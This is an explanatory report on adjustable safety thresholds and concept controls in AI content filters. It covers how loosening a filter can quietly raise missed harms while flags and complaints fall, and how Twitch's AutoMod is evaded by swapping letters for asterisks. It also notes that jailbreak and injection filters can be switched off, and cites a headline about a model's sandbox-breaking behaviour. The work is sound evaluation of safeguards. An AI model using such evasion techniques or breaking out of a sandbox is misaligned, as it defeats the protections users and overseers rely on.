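# Adjustable AI safety thresholds: do named controls give deployers oversight or weaken safeguards?

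## What is a safety threshold, and what happens when a deployer moves it?

A safety threshold is the score at which an AI system's safeguard blocks a message or sends it to a person for review. Companies that build products on someone else's AI model can often set that score separately for each category of content. A studio that writes battle scenes, for example, might be strict on sexual content and looser on violence. Newer designs, most of them still in research, let people turn a named idea such as "threat" up or down inside the model itself. These controls are useful because a children's reading app and a crime archive need different safeguards, and the company running the product usually knows its users better than the model's maker does. But they also let a company lower the protection its users think they have, and the company may not realise it has done so, because the figures it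 normally watches can improve while the protection gets worse.

### Who sets the threshold, and on what

The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a party that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything beyond private, non-professional purposes. A company that builds another firm's model into its own product may count as a provider too. Here, the provider is the company that makes a model or filter and offers it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Some providers call the deployer an "operator", a term that in the Act also covers importers and distributors. The user is the person who types the message or reads the reply. If a bank runs its customer chat on a Google model,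 Google is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the bank's customer is the user.

The safeguard is usually a safety classifier, a model that scores each prompt or reply for the likelihood or severity of harm. In a sample from Google's *Safety and content filters*, one reply scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.11 for hate speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter sorts each score into one of four levels, from negligible to high. It blocks this reply because the reply reaches the level at which the deployer has chosen to start blocking.

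A threshold turns a graded score into a decision to block or allow an item. The safeguard can err by letting a harmful item through (a missed harm) or by stopping a harmless one (a wrongful block). Lowering the score at which blocking starts makes the filter stricter, which reduces missed harms but increases wrongful blocks. Raising it makes the filter looser and has the opposite effect. People who talk about "lowering" a safeguard usually mean raising this score, so "strict" and "loose" are clearer.

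Moving the threshold doesn't change how well the classifier tells harmful messages from harmless ones. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of the commercial text-safety product Tuteliq Detect on synthetic messages, reports an unusually clear case. On English messages about gambling harm, the product's risk scores separated harmful from harmless perfectly, so some cutoff would have sorted every message correctly. The product's own rule for recommending action still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

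Adjusting a threshold also has little effect unless the classifier's scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a safety classifier that reasons before it gives a verdict. Because 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, a slider would change almost none of its decisions. When the researchers limited it to blocking 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

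### Likely harm and grave harm

A "score" can refer to either probability or severity. Probability is the classifier's confidence that an item belongs to a harm category, and severity is how bad the harm would be if it does. Google's *Safety settings* compares the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many readers would call the second more severe. According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, friendly insults can rate high on probability and low on severity, while a historical discussion that mentions violence can rate low on probability and high on severity.

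The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but a filter may act on only one of them. On the Gemini API, the interface through which developers reach Google's models, the adjustable filters block on probability alone, although another Google service can use both scores. A deployer who switches from blocking "medium and above" to blocking only "high" therefore lets through content that the classifier rated as moderately likely to be harmful, some of which can be severely harmful. The deployer may wrongly suppose that only milder material gets through.

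### One filter at two thresholds

In a hypothetical example, a deployer runs a forum that carries 100,000 messages a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. At a strict threshold, the deployer's filter catches 900 of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 2,970 of the 99,000 harmless ones. When the deployer switches to a loose threshold, the same filter catches 700 harmful messages and wrongly blocks 495 harmless ones.

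| Per 100,000 messages (invented figures) | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 700 |
| Missed harms | 100 | 300 |
| Wrongful blocks | 2,970 | 495 |
| All flagged messages | 3,870 | 1,195 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 59% |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 96.9% | 99.2% |

Missed harms have tripled. The number of flagged messages has fallen from 3,870 to 1,195, the share of flags that are correct has more than doubled, and even overall accuracy has risen.

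The 23% at the strict setting looks like the mark of a poor classifier, but the filter wrongly blocks only 3% of harmless messages. The trouble is that there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one, so 3% of the harmless ones far outnumber 90% of the harmful ones. In general, let *p* be the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it wrongly blocks. The share of flags that are right is then

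*r* × *p* / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.01, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.03, this comes to 0.009 / 0.0387, or 23%. Loosening the threshold cuts *r* by less than a quarter but *f* by five-sixths, so the result rises to 59%.

The same arithmetic applies to real products. Tuteliq Detect wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless English messages, depending on the category. For the three of six categories with at least one false alarm, the error rates Tuzhykov measured imply that only 18% to 36% of flags would be right if 1% of traffic were harmful.

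After the change, the deployer sees a moderation queue less than a third of its old size, and most of what remains deserves the moderators' time. Complaints also fall, because wrongly blocked users notice and object, and there are now a sixth as many of them. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats successful appeals as a lower bound on wrongful removals, since each is a removal that the platform itself reversed. Appeals provide no such bound on missed harms, because in those cases there is no block to appeal.

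People who receive a harmful message may report it. If each harmful message has one recipient, and recipients report as often as wrongly blocked users complain, the number of people with a grievance still falls from 3,070 to 795. A deployer who counts all complaints together would see a drop of about three-quarters, and would have to count reports of harm separately to see that they had tripled.

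The loose threshold may still be reasonable. It avoids 2,475 wrongful blocks but misses 200 more harms, a ratio of roughly twelve to one. Many people would accept that trade if the missed harms were mostly crude insults, but few would if they were encouragements to suicide. A deployer can't judge the trade from the counts alone, without seeing the 200 missed cases.

### Finding what the filter let through

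To count missed harms, someone has to check the messages the filter passed. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user flagged it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing", and called prevalence, a measure of the violating content people see, its most important metric.

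Checking only the posts that a moderation service has labelled does not show how many harmful posts it missed. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) is an outside audit of Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. The researchers read 1,000 posts that the network's default moderation service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They then read 1,000 posts drawn at random and found that the service had caught only about 22% of those they judged harmful. The researchers made these judgments themselves, and other readers might have judged some posts differently.

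Safety classifiers for AI models can show the same pattern. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of AI content moderators, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models did on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

Detecting the effect of a threshold change by sampling requires reading many messages. In the invented forum, about one passed message in 960 is harmful at the strict threshold and about one in 330 at the loose one. A moderator who reads 1,000 passed messages should expect to find about one harmful message at the strict threshold and three at the loose one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The change would become clear only at around 10,000 messages, where the expected counts are about ten and thirty. *Measuring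 the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes one way to reduce this work. The system samples more heavily from content that many people saw or that looks risky, corrects the estimate for this bias, and uses a language model to label the sample.

### Where a control sits and how long a change lasts

The forum's filter checks what goes into or comes out of the model or service it protects, and leaves the rest alone. Google describes its own filters this way, as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. If a deployer loosens such a filter, the model writes the same things but more of them reach the user. A deployer that has kept its old scores can estimate the effect in advance by counting how many past messages would fall on the other side of the new threshold.

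A control can also adjust a concept inside the model, meaning a property with a human-readable name, such as "threat" or "self-harm", that the model computes and uses in its decision. The simplest design is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts a set of named concepts and then makes its decision from them. Turning "threat" down changes how the model reaches its decision, and in a model that writes text, it can change the text as well. The deployer has to run the model again to see the effect, because scores from before the change are a poor guide to it. The effect also depends heavily on whether the property labeled "threat" really is threat.

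Changes also differ in how long they last. Suppose a model scores "I'm going to murder you at chess tonight" as a threat, and a moderator sets the score to zero and releases the message. That is a single-case correction, known as an intervention in research on concept models. If the deployer then halves the weight of "threat" to reduce such errors, that is a standing setting, which applies to every later item until someone changes it. Ordinary filter thresholds are also standing settings.

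*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight to include both reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters, but the two place very different demands on the person. The moderator can read the chess message, and a mistake affects only that message, whereas a deployer who changes a standing setting is deciding about messages that nobody has read. In the invented forum, moving from strict to loose changed the outcome for 2,675 messages a month, 200 of them harmful. A team could be excellent at correcting single cases without knowing what its standing settings do.

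### What would count as oversight

A person needs more than a control to oversee an AI system effectively. Sterz and colleagues argue that people who oversee a system to reduce risk need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation and of the effects of intervening, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They rule out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, similarly calls oversight meaningful when a person's involvement improves the system's decisions, rather than being a formality or symbolic gesture (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

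A deployer has oversight of a safety threshold if it can foresee what a change will do, see what the change did, and reverse it, and if someone is accountable for the change.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a governance framework for coordinating clinical care, sets out a procedure for choosing any adjustable cutoff. The system starts in "shadow mode", recording every verdict without acting on it. Once it has a few hundred cases, clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample weighted towards those near the cutoff. The person in charge then weighs the burden of alerts against the misses, and records the chosen value and the reason for it. The procedure returns a threshold to shadow mode when signs of alert fatigue pass a ceiling. This trigger fits the forum example poorly, because a threshold that is too loose produces few alerts and would be unlikely to set it off.

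To see the effect of moving a threshold, a deployer has to check cases on both sides of it. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks organisations to sample both positive and negative outcomes from their decision logs, which for a filter means passed messages as well as blocked ones. A human reviewer can still miss errors on either side because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite evidence from settings such as aviation that people overlooked problems a system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice.

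Reversing a threshold change requires a record of the old value and people who are free to restore it. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Poland's employment offices had formal authority to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but as the EDPS recounts, some local managers discouraged or forbade them from using that authority. Restoring the strict threshold also affects only later messages, so it does not take back the 200 extra harmful ones that a month at the loose threshold puts in front of the forum's members.

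On accountability, the EDPS checklist calls for documented roles, a record of every override, and a review of the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. Without documented roles and override records, a deployer that discovers a loose threshold may be unable to say who chose it or why.

### What would count as quiet weakening

Quiet weakening happens when protection falls and the people who rely on it cannot tell. If the forum announces that it has loosened its filter and publishes an estimate of the extra missed harms, protection has still fallen, but members can object, take more care or leave. They can do none of these things if it moves the slider and keeps its old safety page. A deployer that watches only flags and complaints could weaken its own safeguard without meaning to and report the result to its board as an improvement.

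A single threshold change can give a deployer oversight and also quietly weaken a safeguard. A deployer would pass all four tests if it tested a looser threshold in advance, sampled the messages that threshold let through, kept the old value on file and had a named manager sign off. But if it didn't tell its users about the change, they would unknowingly rely on a weaker protection and have no oversight of the deployer.

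Partly for this reason, providers keep some safeguards fixed, so deployers cannot change them. Google, for example, always blocks content that endangers child safety, whatever the deployer's other settings.

Protection can also change when nobody adjusts a setting. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines filters that stay fixed, along with their thresholds, while the provider updates the underlying model. The study measures the share of harmful items the filter catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags, before and after the update. It counts the filter as damaged if wrongful flags at least double or fall by at least half. In the second case, the filter "fails open". The deployer would see fewer flags and complaints, much as it would after loosening the threshold, but its log would show no change to the setting.

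## What safety settings do deployers get, and do they work as labelled?

Google and Microsoft both let deployers choose how strictly to filter each named category of harm. The two companies' levels measure different things, although the settings look similar. By default, Google's recent models apply no adjustable filtering, and Microsoft applies a moderate amount. Researchers who have tested such filters find that a control's name and level are often a poor guide to what it will block.

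### What Google and Microsoft let deployers change

The table compares safety settings for the Gemini API as of October 2026, Vertex AI as of June 2026, and Azure as of February 2025. Vertex AI is the cloud platform that Google now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The Azure settings come from Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* and may have changed since.

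| | Gemini API | Vertex AI | Azure AI Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable harm categories | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content, jailbreak | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content | Violence, hate, sexual, self-harm |
| What a level measures | Probability | Probability alone, or probability and severity | Severity |
| Blocking levels | High only; medium and above; low and above | High only; medium and above; low and above | High only; medium and above; low and above |
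| Default | Off, from Gemini 2.5 on | Off, from Gemini 2.5 Flash on | Medium and above |
| Needs the provider's approval | None of the listed levels | Scoring without blocking | Scoring without blocking; no filtering |
| Fixed safeguards | Core harms, such as content that endangers children | Child sexual abuse material, personally identifiable information | None named for these categories |

"Medium and above" appears in all three columns, but it means at least a moderate chance of harm on the Gemini API and at least moderately grave harm on Azure. A deployer that copies the setting from one to the other gets a different filter. Settings can also differ within Vertex AI. According to Google, its programming interface normally blocks a reply if either the probability or the severity score reaches the chosen level, whereas its web console considers only probability. If two engineers at the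 same company both choose to block only "high", one through code and the other through the console, a reply with low probability and high severity will be blocked for the first but not the second.

Google leaves the adjustable filters off by default because it considers its models safe enough for most uses without them, and it advises deployers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. Any category a deployer doesn't set stays at the default, so a team that sets a strict level only for hate speech has no adjustable filter for harassment. Vertex AI's documentation could also mislead a hurried reader, because the main description gives the default as "off" but one list of options still marks "medium and above" as the default.

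The approval rules make it harder to observe a filter before relying on it. Vertex AI's "block none" setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it. Anyone can use "off", but it returns no scores. Azure's equivalent of "block none", called "annotate only", required approval in early 2025. Only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not giving anyone new that status at the time. A deployer would need one of these settings to run a filter in ClinGuard's "shadow mode", without acting on its results. A deployer on Vertex AI can come close by blocking only "high" and saving the scores of everything that passes. Google's services withhold the text of blocked replies, though, so the deployer has to judge those blocks from the prompt and the category.

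Azure's approval rule covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, but any customer could switch off the filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safeguards. The filter for malicious instructions hidden in documents that the model reads was off by default. A deployer could therefore keep all four harm categories at their defaults and still make the system easier to attack.

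### Looser safeguards by application

Anthropic instead offers its most capable model as two products, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply through one of two verification programmes. Deployers therefore choose between two levels of safeguards, and Anthropic decides who may use the looser one.

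Anthropic has also loosened the stricter setting since launch. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on certain topics. It had tuned these safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, and said they would catch some harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce wrongful ones, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, which can serve either medicine or an attacker. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic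 considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

That may well be right, since a better classifier can block far fewer requests without missing any more harmful ones. But a drop in blocks doesn't prove it, because loosening the threshold would also reduce blocks, as it did in the invented forum. To tell the two apart, Anthropic or an outside tester would have to run the same harmful requests against the old and new safeguards and count how many got through each.

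Access by application suits rare, very serious harms where the risk depends mainly on who is asking. A request to find a flaw in software may read the same whether it comes from the firm that maintains the software or from a thief, so no text classifier can reliably tell them apart. Checking the applicant adds information that the message doesn't contain. A slider makes more sense for deciding how much swearing a game studio may have in its dialogue, because an application would be slow.

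### Why deployers want looser filters

In an undated post, *A Vision For The Future Of LLM Trust & Safety*, the GDELT Project reports that when it ran news coverage from around the world through commercial language models, many companies' filters blocked articles that documented discrimination, covered LGBTQ+ communities or concerned religions other than Christianity. The project also worries about law firms that use a model to search document archives for evidence. If the filter drops every document that describes discrimination against a minority, the firm may lose the documents it needs.

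In the post, the GDELT Project blames incentives. A provider can suffer legal and reputational damage from a harmful reply but loses almost nothing by refusing, so it errs towards blocking. A newsroom, however, loses out directly when it can't process an article, and its staff were going to read the story anyway. This is a good argument for letting deployers adjust the threshold. The post gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how common wrongful blocks are, but researchers have since measured very high rates of them on one large platform.

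But a looser threshold solves only part of the newsroom's problem. If a classifier gives a report about a hate crime the same score as a piece of hate speech, any threshold will either allow both or block both.

The GDELT Project would prefer that providers monitor each customer's usual pattern of use, as security teams do with computer networks, instead of filtering each reply on its own. A newsroom whose replies usually broke the rules 10% of the time could carry on, but a sudden rise would bring in a human reviewer. A new customer would face strict blocking until it had earned some trust. This would spare the newsroom many wrongful blocks and make an abrupt account hijacking easier to notice. But a customer that had produced serious harm at a low, steady rate from the start would look normal. The plan would also have the provider make the judgment that a slider leaves to the deployer.

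### What a hate-speech setting catches on Twitch

Twitch, a live-streaming platform, gives each streamer a chat filter called AutoMod, with named categories and five levels from "no filtering" to "maximum filtering". The streamer is in the deployer's position. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They set up private streams and had bots post over 107,000 comments from four research collections of hateful and harmless text. They focused on the four hate filters, which cover misogyny and hatred based on disability, on race, ethnicity and religion, and on sex, sexuality and gender.

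With all four at maximum, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. It caught 41% in a collection that people had written to fool hate-speech classifiers, and 19% of real social media posts that every annotator had judged offensive. It caught 7% and 6% in two collections of implicit hate, which relies on stereotype and insinuation and contains few slurs. AutoMod also wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless messages overall.

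AutoMod's level made little difference on the collection of implicitly hateful messages, where the researchers tried every level. AutoMod caught 5.31% of the messages at the lowest active level, 6.31% at the second, 6.40% at the third and 6.42% at the maximum. A streamer who went from the second level to the fourth would have caught about one more in every thousand hateful messages. Implicit hate is hard to detect, and the levels might differ more on cruder abuse.

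The same change did cause more harmless speech to be flagged. Shukla and colleagues took 20 sensitive phrases and had a language model use them in educational or supportive sentences of the kind Twitch's guidelines allow. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at the second level and 98.5% at maximum. One of the messages it stopped was "All LGBTQ people should live freely". This result and the one for insinuation come from different test sets, so they don't give a single trade-off, but a supportive Twitch community that chose "maximum" would have lost much of its conversation for very little protection against insinuation.

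To find out why, the researchers took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had passed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for it. AutoMod caught all 110. When they disguised sensitive phrases by replacing some letters with asterisks, its catch rate fell from 100% to 4%. The control is labelled "discrimination", but it mostly detects words from a list, or something close to one. That explains why it passes insults that don't contain those words and blocks kind sentences that do.

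The misogyny filter was the least specific of the four, because a larger share of what it flagged belonged in one of the other three categories. A streamer who turned it down to allow frank talk about sexism could have unknowingly weakened protection against other kinds of hatred.

The researchers sent Twitch their findings before publishing, and the company may have improved AutoMod since the test. General-purpose language models given Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod on the same messages, so a better filter was possible at the time.

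### Can one classifier serve strict and loose rules?

AutoMod's levels may do so little because the system behind them never learned to grade messages by how bad they are. Developers similarly train many AI safety filters on examples marked "safe" or "unsafe" under one policy, and deployers then try to get several levels of strictness from the resulting score.

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests filters under three rules of differing strictness. Annotators, working from a language model's suggested labels, sorted 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies into five tiers, from benign to extreme. The strict rule allows only benign items, the moderate rule also allows the low tier, and the loose rule allows everything up to moderate severity, so a filter should block only the top two tiers. The researchers used a further set of labelled examples to adjust each open filter's threshold for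 each rule.

They scored the filters by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of harmful items caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one. F1 ignores the harmless items that the filter correctly passes, which are the great majority in most real traffic. It also treats a missed harm and a wrongful block as equally bad, so a deployer that tunes for F1 accepts that weighting. In the invented forum, F1 rises from 37% at the strict threshold to 64% at the loose one, although the loose one misses three times as many harms.

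Qwen3Guard, an open filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 83.0 on prompts under the strict rule, 75.2 under the moderate one and 67.1 under the loose one, a drop of 19.2% from strict to loose. On replies, it scored lowest under the strict rule, at 69.2, and highest under the moderate one, at 81.2. Someone who tested the filter at one level would have had little idea how it would perform at another.

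The 19.2% needs careful interpretation because the share of prompts counted as harmful falls from half under the strict rule to a quarter under the loose one. A filter that flags every prompt would score 66.7 under the strict rule and 40 under the loose one, with no change in its ability. Some of Qwen3Guard's fall on prompts therefore comes from the change in the mix of harmful and harmless items.

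By the same calculation, other filters failed worse. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 under the strict rule, on both prompts and replies. That is exactly what a filter would score by flagging everything, which suggests that tuning had lowered the threshold until nothing could pass. WildGuard, another open filter, scored 77.5 on replies under the moderate rule at its ordinary setting, but 54.55 after tuning, which is again the score for flagging everything. A deployer who asked for "strict" or "moderate" in this way would have received a filter that blocked all its traffic.

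Ding and colleagues propose their filter, FlexGuard, as a remedy. They had a language model score training examples for severity from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. They then adjusted the scores so that examples labelled safe fell between 0 and 40 and those labelled unsafe between 40 and 100, which corrected scores that contradicted the original labels. They trained FlexGuard to identify each example's category and approximate its score. Deployers can use the rubric's cutoffs, blocking content from a score of 20 under a strict rule, 40 under a moderate one and 60 under a loose one. Alternatively, they can choose a cutoff by testing every option on labelled examples.

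With cutoffs chosen in the second way, FlexGuard scored 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 on prompts. It was tested on the same changing mix as Qwen3Guard and beat it by 11 points under the loose rule. That result is better evidence than the 19.2% figure that the older design has trouble with levels. The gain came from training the filter on severity. When the researchers trained a version on graded scores that added nothing to the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it averaged 64.6, almost the same as a version trained only on the two labels. A slider with a hundred positions is no use if deployers mistake the classifier's confidence score for a measure of how bad the content is.

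The test somewhat favoured FlexGuard, whose training scores come from the same rubric as the test's severity tiers, and everything was in English. On established tests with a single fixed rule, it had no clear lead, scoring 84.0 on prompts against 84.4 for the best competitor. Severity is also hard to agree on, so two competent people could set a filter to "moderate" and expect different things from it. The language model that proposed labels for the test matched the human annotators on only 70% of prompts and 63% of replies.

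### The right threshold differs between services

A threshold that works well in one product can work badly in another, even with the same classifier. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) shows this with a guard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. The guard reviews each action before it happens, then allows it, asks the user to confirm it, or refuses it.

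The guard assigns a probability to each of the three outcomes. If "refuse" is the most probable, it refuses, and no setting can change that. Otherwise it computes

*q* = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)),

and goes ahead only if *q* is at least as high as the threshold. A higher threshold means more questions. If the guard gives an action a 54% chance of "execute", 36% of "ask" and 10% of "refuse", then *q* is 0.6. The action goes ahead at a threshold of 0.5, and the user gets a question at 0.7.

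For each service, the researchers found the balanced threshold, which minimises the sum of two error rates: how often the guard asks when it should go ahead, and how often it goes ahead when it should ask. The threshold was 0.78 for a password-management service they had classed as high risk, 0.50 for a medium-risk database service and 0.38 for a low-risk customer-support ticketing service. They conclude that riskier services have more cautious balanced thresholds.

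The experiment suggests that the three balanced thresholds differ because the guard's scores are distributed differently on each service. The balanced threshold gives both errors the same weight everywhere, so it doesn't account for mistakes with passwords being more harmful than mistakes with support tickets. An action with *q* at 0.6 would prompt a question on the password service, where the threshold is 0.78, but would be executed on the ticketing service, where it is 0.38. A deployer that wants extra caution with passwords because of the potential harm would have to set the threshold above 0.78. Using the ticketing service's 0.38 for passwords would let through many actions that should have prompted a question.

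Chen and colleagues also tested the guard on an email service that was new to it, using the threshold of 0.68 that had balanced needless and missed questions in the main test. Needless questions rose from 5.1% to 16.5% of the actions that should have gone ahead, and missed questions rose from 5.0% to 7.7%. The guard still refused 93.5% of the actions it should refuse. They recommend tuning the threshold separately for each service and warn that this may take some trial and error.

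A deployer can use this control to decide how often to bother the user, but not to permit an action that the guard would refuse. Content filters could include the same restriction. It limits the harm a careless setting can cause but does not eliminate it, because the guard failed to refuse about 7% of the actions it should have refused in the main test.

### When the rule changes and not just its strictness

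A threshold only makes a filter stricter or looser, and deployers often need something else. A medical school may want to allow nudity in anatomical pictures and block it elsewhere. Loosening the "sexually explicit" filter admits both anatomy and pornography if they get similar scores. The school needs a different rule, and some newer filters are meant to support this by taking a written policy as input along with each item.

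Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested image filters under five policies. The most permissive policy allowed every picture, and the most restrictive, which forbade even a kiss, classed 59% as unsafe. Filters trained on one policy did badly under the others, and some became worse at following instructions in general. The researchers also report that Llama Guard's users can exempt a category but have to retrain the filter to change how the categories are structured, while ShieldGemma's users can rewrite the prompt or move a threshold.

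Accuracy alone can hide this weakness, so *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores filters on pairs, each showing the same image before and after a policy change. The tests put 265 images under changing combinations of 28 policies, and nearly every image was allowed under some and forbidden under others. The policy shift score gives credit only if the filter judges the image correctly both times. A filter that blocks nearly everything can earn an F1 of about 66 when half the cases deserve blocking, but it fails on nearly every pair.

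| Image filter or model (averages) | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 76.9 | 72.1 |

None of the existing specialised filters scored above 10.5 on policy shifts. They recognised risky pictures but blocked or passed them much as before, whatever policy they were given. The general-purpose models did better because they follow written instructions better, and their successors may have narrowed the gap since. Google's October documentation already uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in its examples.

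Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs that combine the same picture with one policy that forbids it and one that allows it. The training penalises the model unless its score for "unsafe" is clearly higher under the policy that forbids the picture, so the model can only succeed by using the policy. It did well on policies like those in the training data, with an F1 of 86.8. On new policies its F1 fell to 67.0, below Gemini's 74.2, although it still handled more of the paired changes correctly than Gemini did. People who judged the images without seeing the answers were right 89% of the time, compared with 78% for PolicyShiftGuard.

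Writing its own policy lets a deployer specify far more than a slider does, but makes it harder to check whether the filter does what was specified. The policy may look sensible while the filter still applies something close to the old one. A deployer can detect this by testing the filter, as the researchers did, on items whose correct answer the new policy reverses.

### Why a setting can change meaning after an update

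A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of harm, so that about 70% of items scored 0.7 are harmful. Deployers tend to read scores and levels as if they were calibrated, but a classifier can be excellent at ranking items and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a deployer blocks every message that scores 0.6 or higher, and a threatening message scores 0.72. The provider then releases a new classifier that ranks messages in the same order but scores each one 25% lower. The threatening message now scores 0.54 and gets through. The new classifier is no worse, but the deployer would have to lower the threshold to 0.45 to block the same messages as before. Named levels don't prevent this and may hide it, because a label such as "medium" stays the same when the underlying scores change.

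Google doesn't update Vertex AI's adjustable filter for a model it has already released, but it may change the filter for the next one. A deployer that stays on one model therefore has a stable filter. A deployer that upgrades may get a new filter and can't keep the old one, because the filter isn't versioned separately from the model. The safety settings in its configuration file would look the same even if the filter had changed. The GDELT Project also complains that the biases of commercial filters shift over time, so that a newsroom could find a whole subject blocked that had caused no trouble before.

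Changes elsewhere in the system can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues kept the same guard but replaced the AI model and software framework that produced the actions it reviewed. The share of missed questions ranged from 5.5% to 14.7%, although only the style of the material reaching the guard had changed.

Calibration can also fail because harm is rarer in one place than in another. Suppose a provider calibrates its filter on a test set in which half the messages are harmful. A score of 0.7 then means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, that a message is harmful. On a forum where 1% of messages are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 where they used to be 1 to 1. If harmful and harmless messages otherwise look the same in both places, the odds for a message with that score fall in proportion:

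2.33 × (1 / 99) ≈ 0.024, which is a probability of about 2.3%.

The forum's owner might reasonably take a score of 0.7 to mean "probably harmful", but would be wrong about 98 times in 100. Half the items in FlexBench, the test that Ding and colleagues built, are benign, so a cutoff that does well there may need to change a lot for ordinary traffic, where a much larger share is benign.

A deployer can guard against all of these by keeping a set of its own messages with agreed labels and running it through the filter after every update. Microsoft similarly recommends that deployers measure harms before choosing a configuration and again once it is in place. Ding and colleagues reserved 400 labelled examples for choosing their cutoffs, a manageable number for a small team. The set should include harmless messages that contain alarming words and harmful messages that don't, because AutoMod got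 such cases wrong at every level the researchers tried.

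## How are named concepts turned into safety controls?

A concept control changes the named values that a system uses to compute its decision or text, whereas a threshold acts on the finished score. Researchers tried such controls on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Others later took a similar approach to building chatbots, a filter that weighs harms, and a language model with about 33,000 named concepts.

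### Overriding a concept score

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea and gave it the name that researchers now use. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concept scores, and the second, *f*, turns those scores into a decision *y*:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The concepts are a "bottleneck" because they are *f*'s only input. In the x-ray model, *g* scores ten features that radiologists look for in a knee, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and *f* converts the ten scores into a grade for the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can replace that score without retraining the model, and *f* recalculates the grade.

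A moderation filter could work the same way. Suppose *g* scores messages for "threat" and "insult", *f* computes 0.7 × threat + 0.3 × insult, and the filter blocks anything that reaches 0.5. The message "I'm going to murder you at chess tonight" gets 0.9 for threat and 0.1 for insult, so it totals 0.66 and is blocked. A moderator can make a single-case correction by setting the message's threat score to zero, which lowers the total to 0.03 and releases the message.

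If the deployer instead halves the weight on "threat" to 0.35, the chess message gets 0.345 and passes. But then a message with no insult can never score above 0.35, so the filter will pass a politely worded death threat even when *g* gives "threat" its highest possible value. The deployer has effectively switched off protection against threats that contain no insult, although the weight on "threat" is still well above zero.

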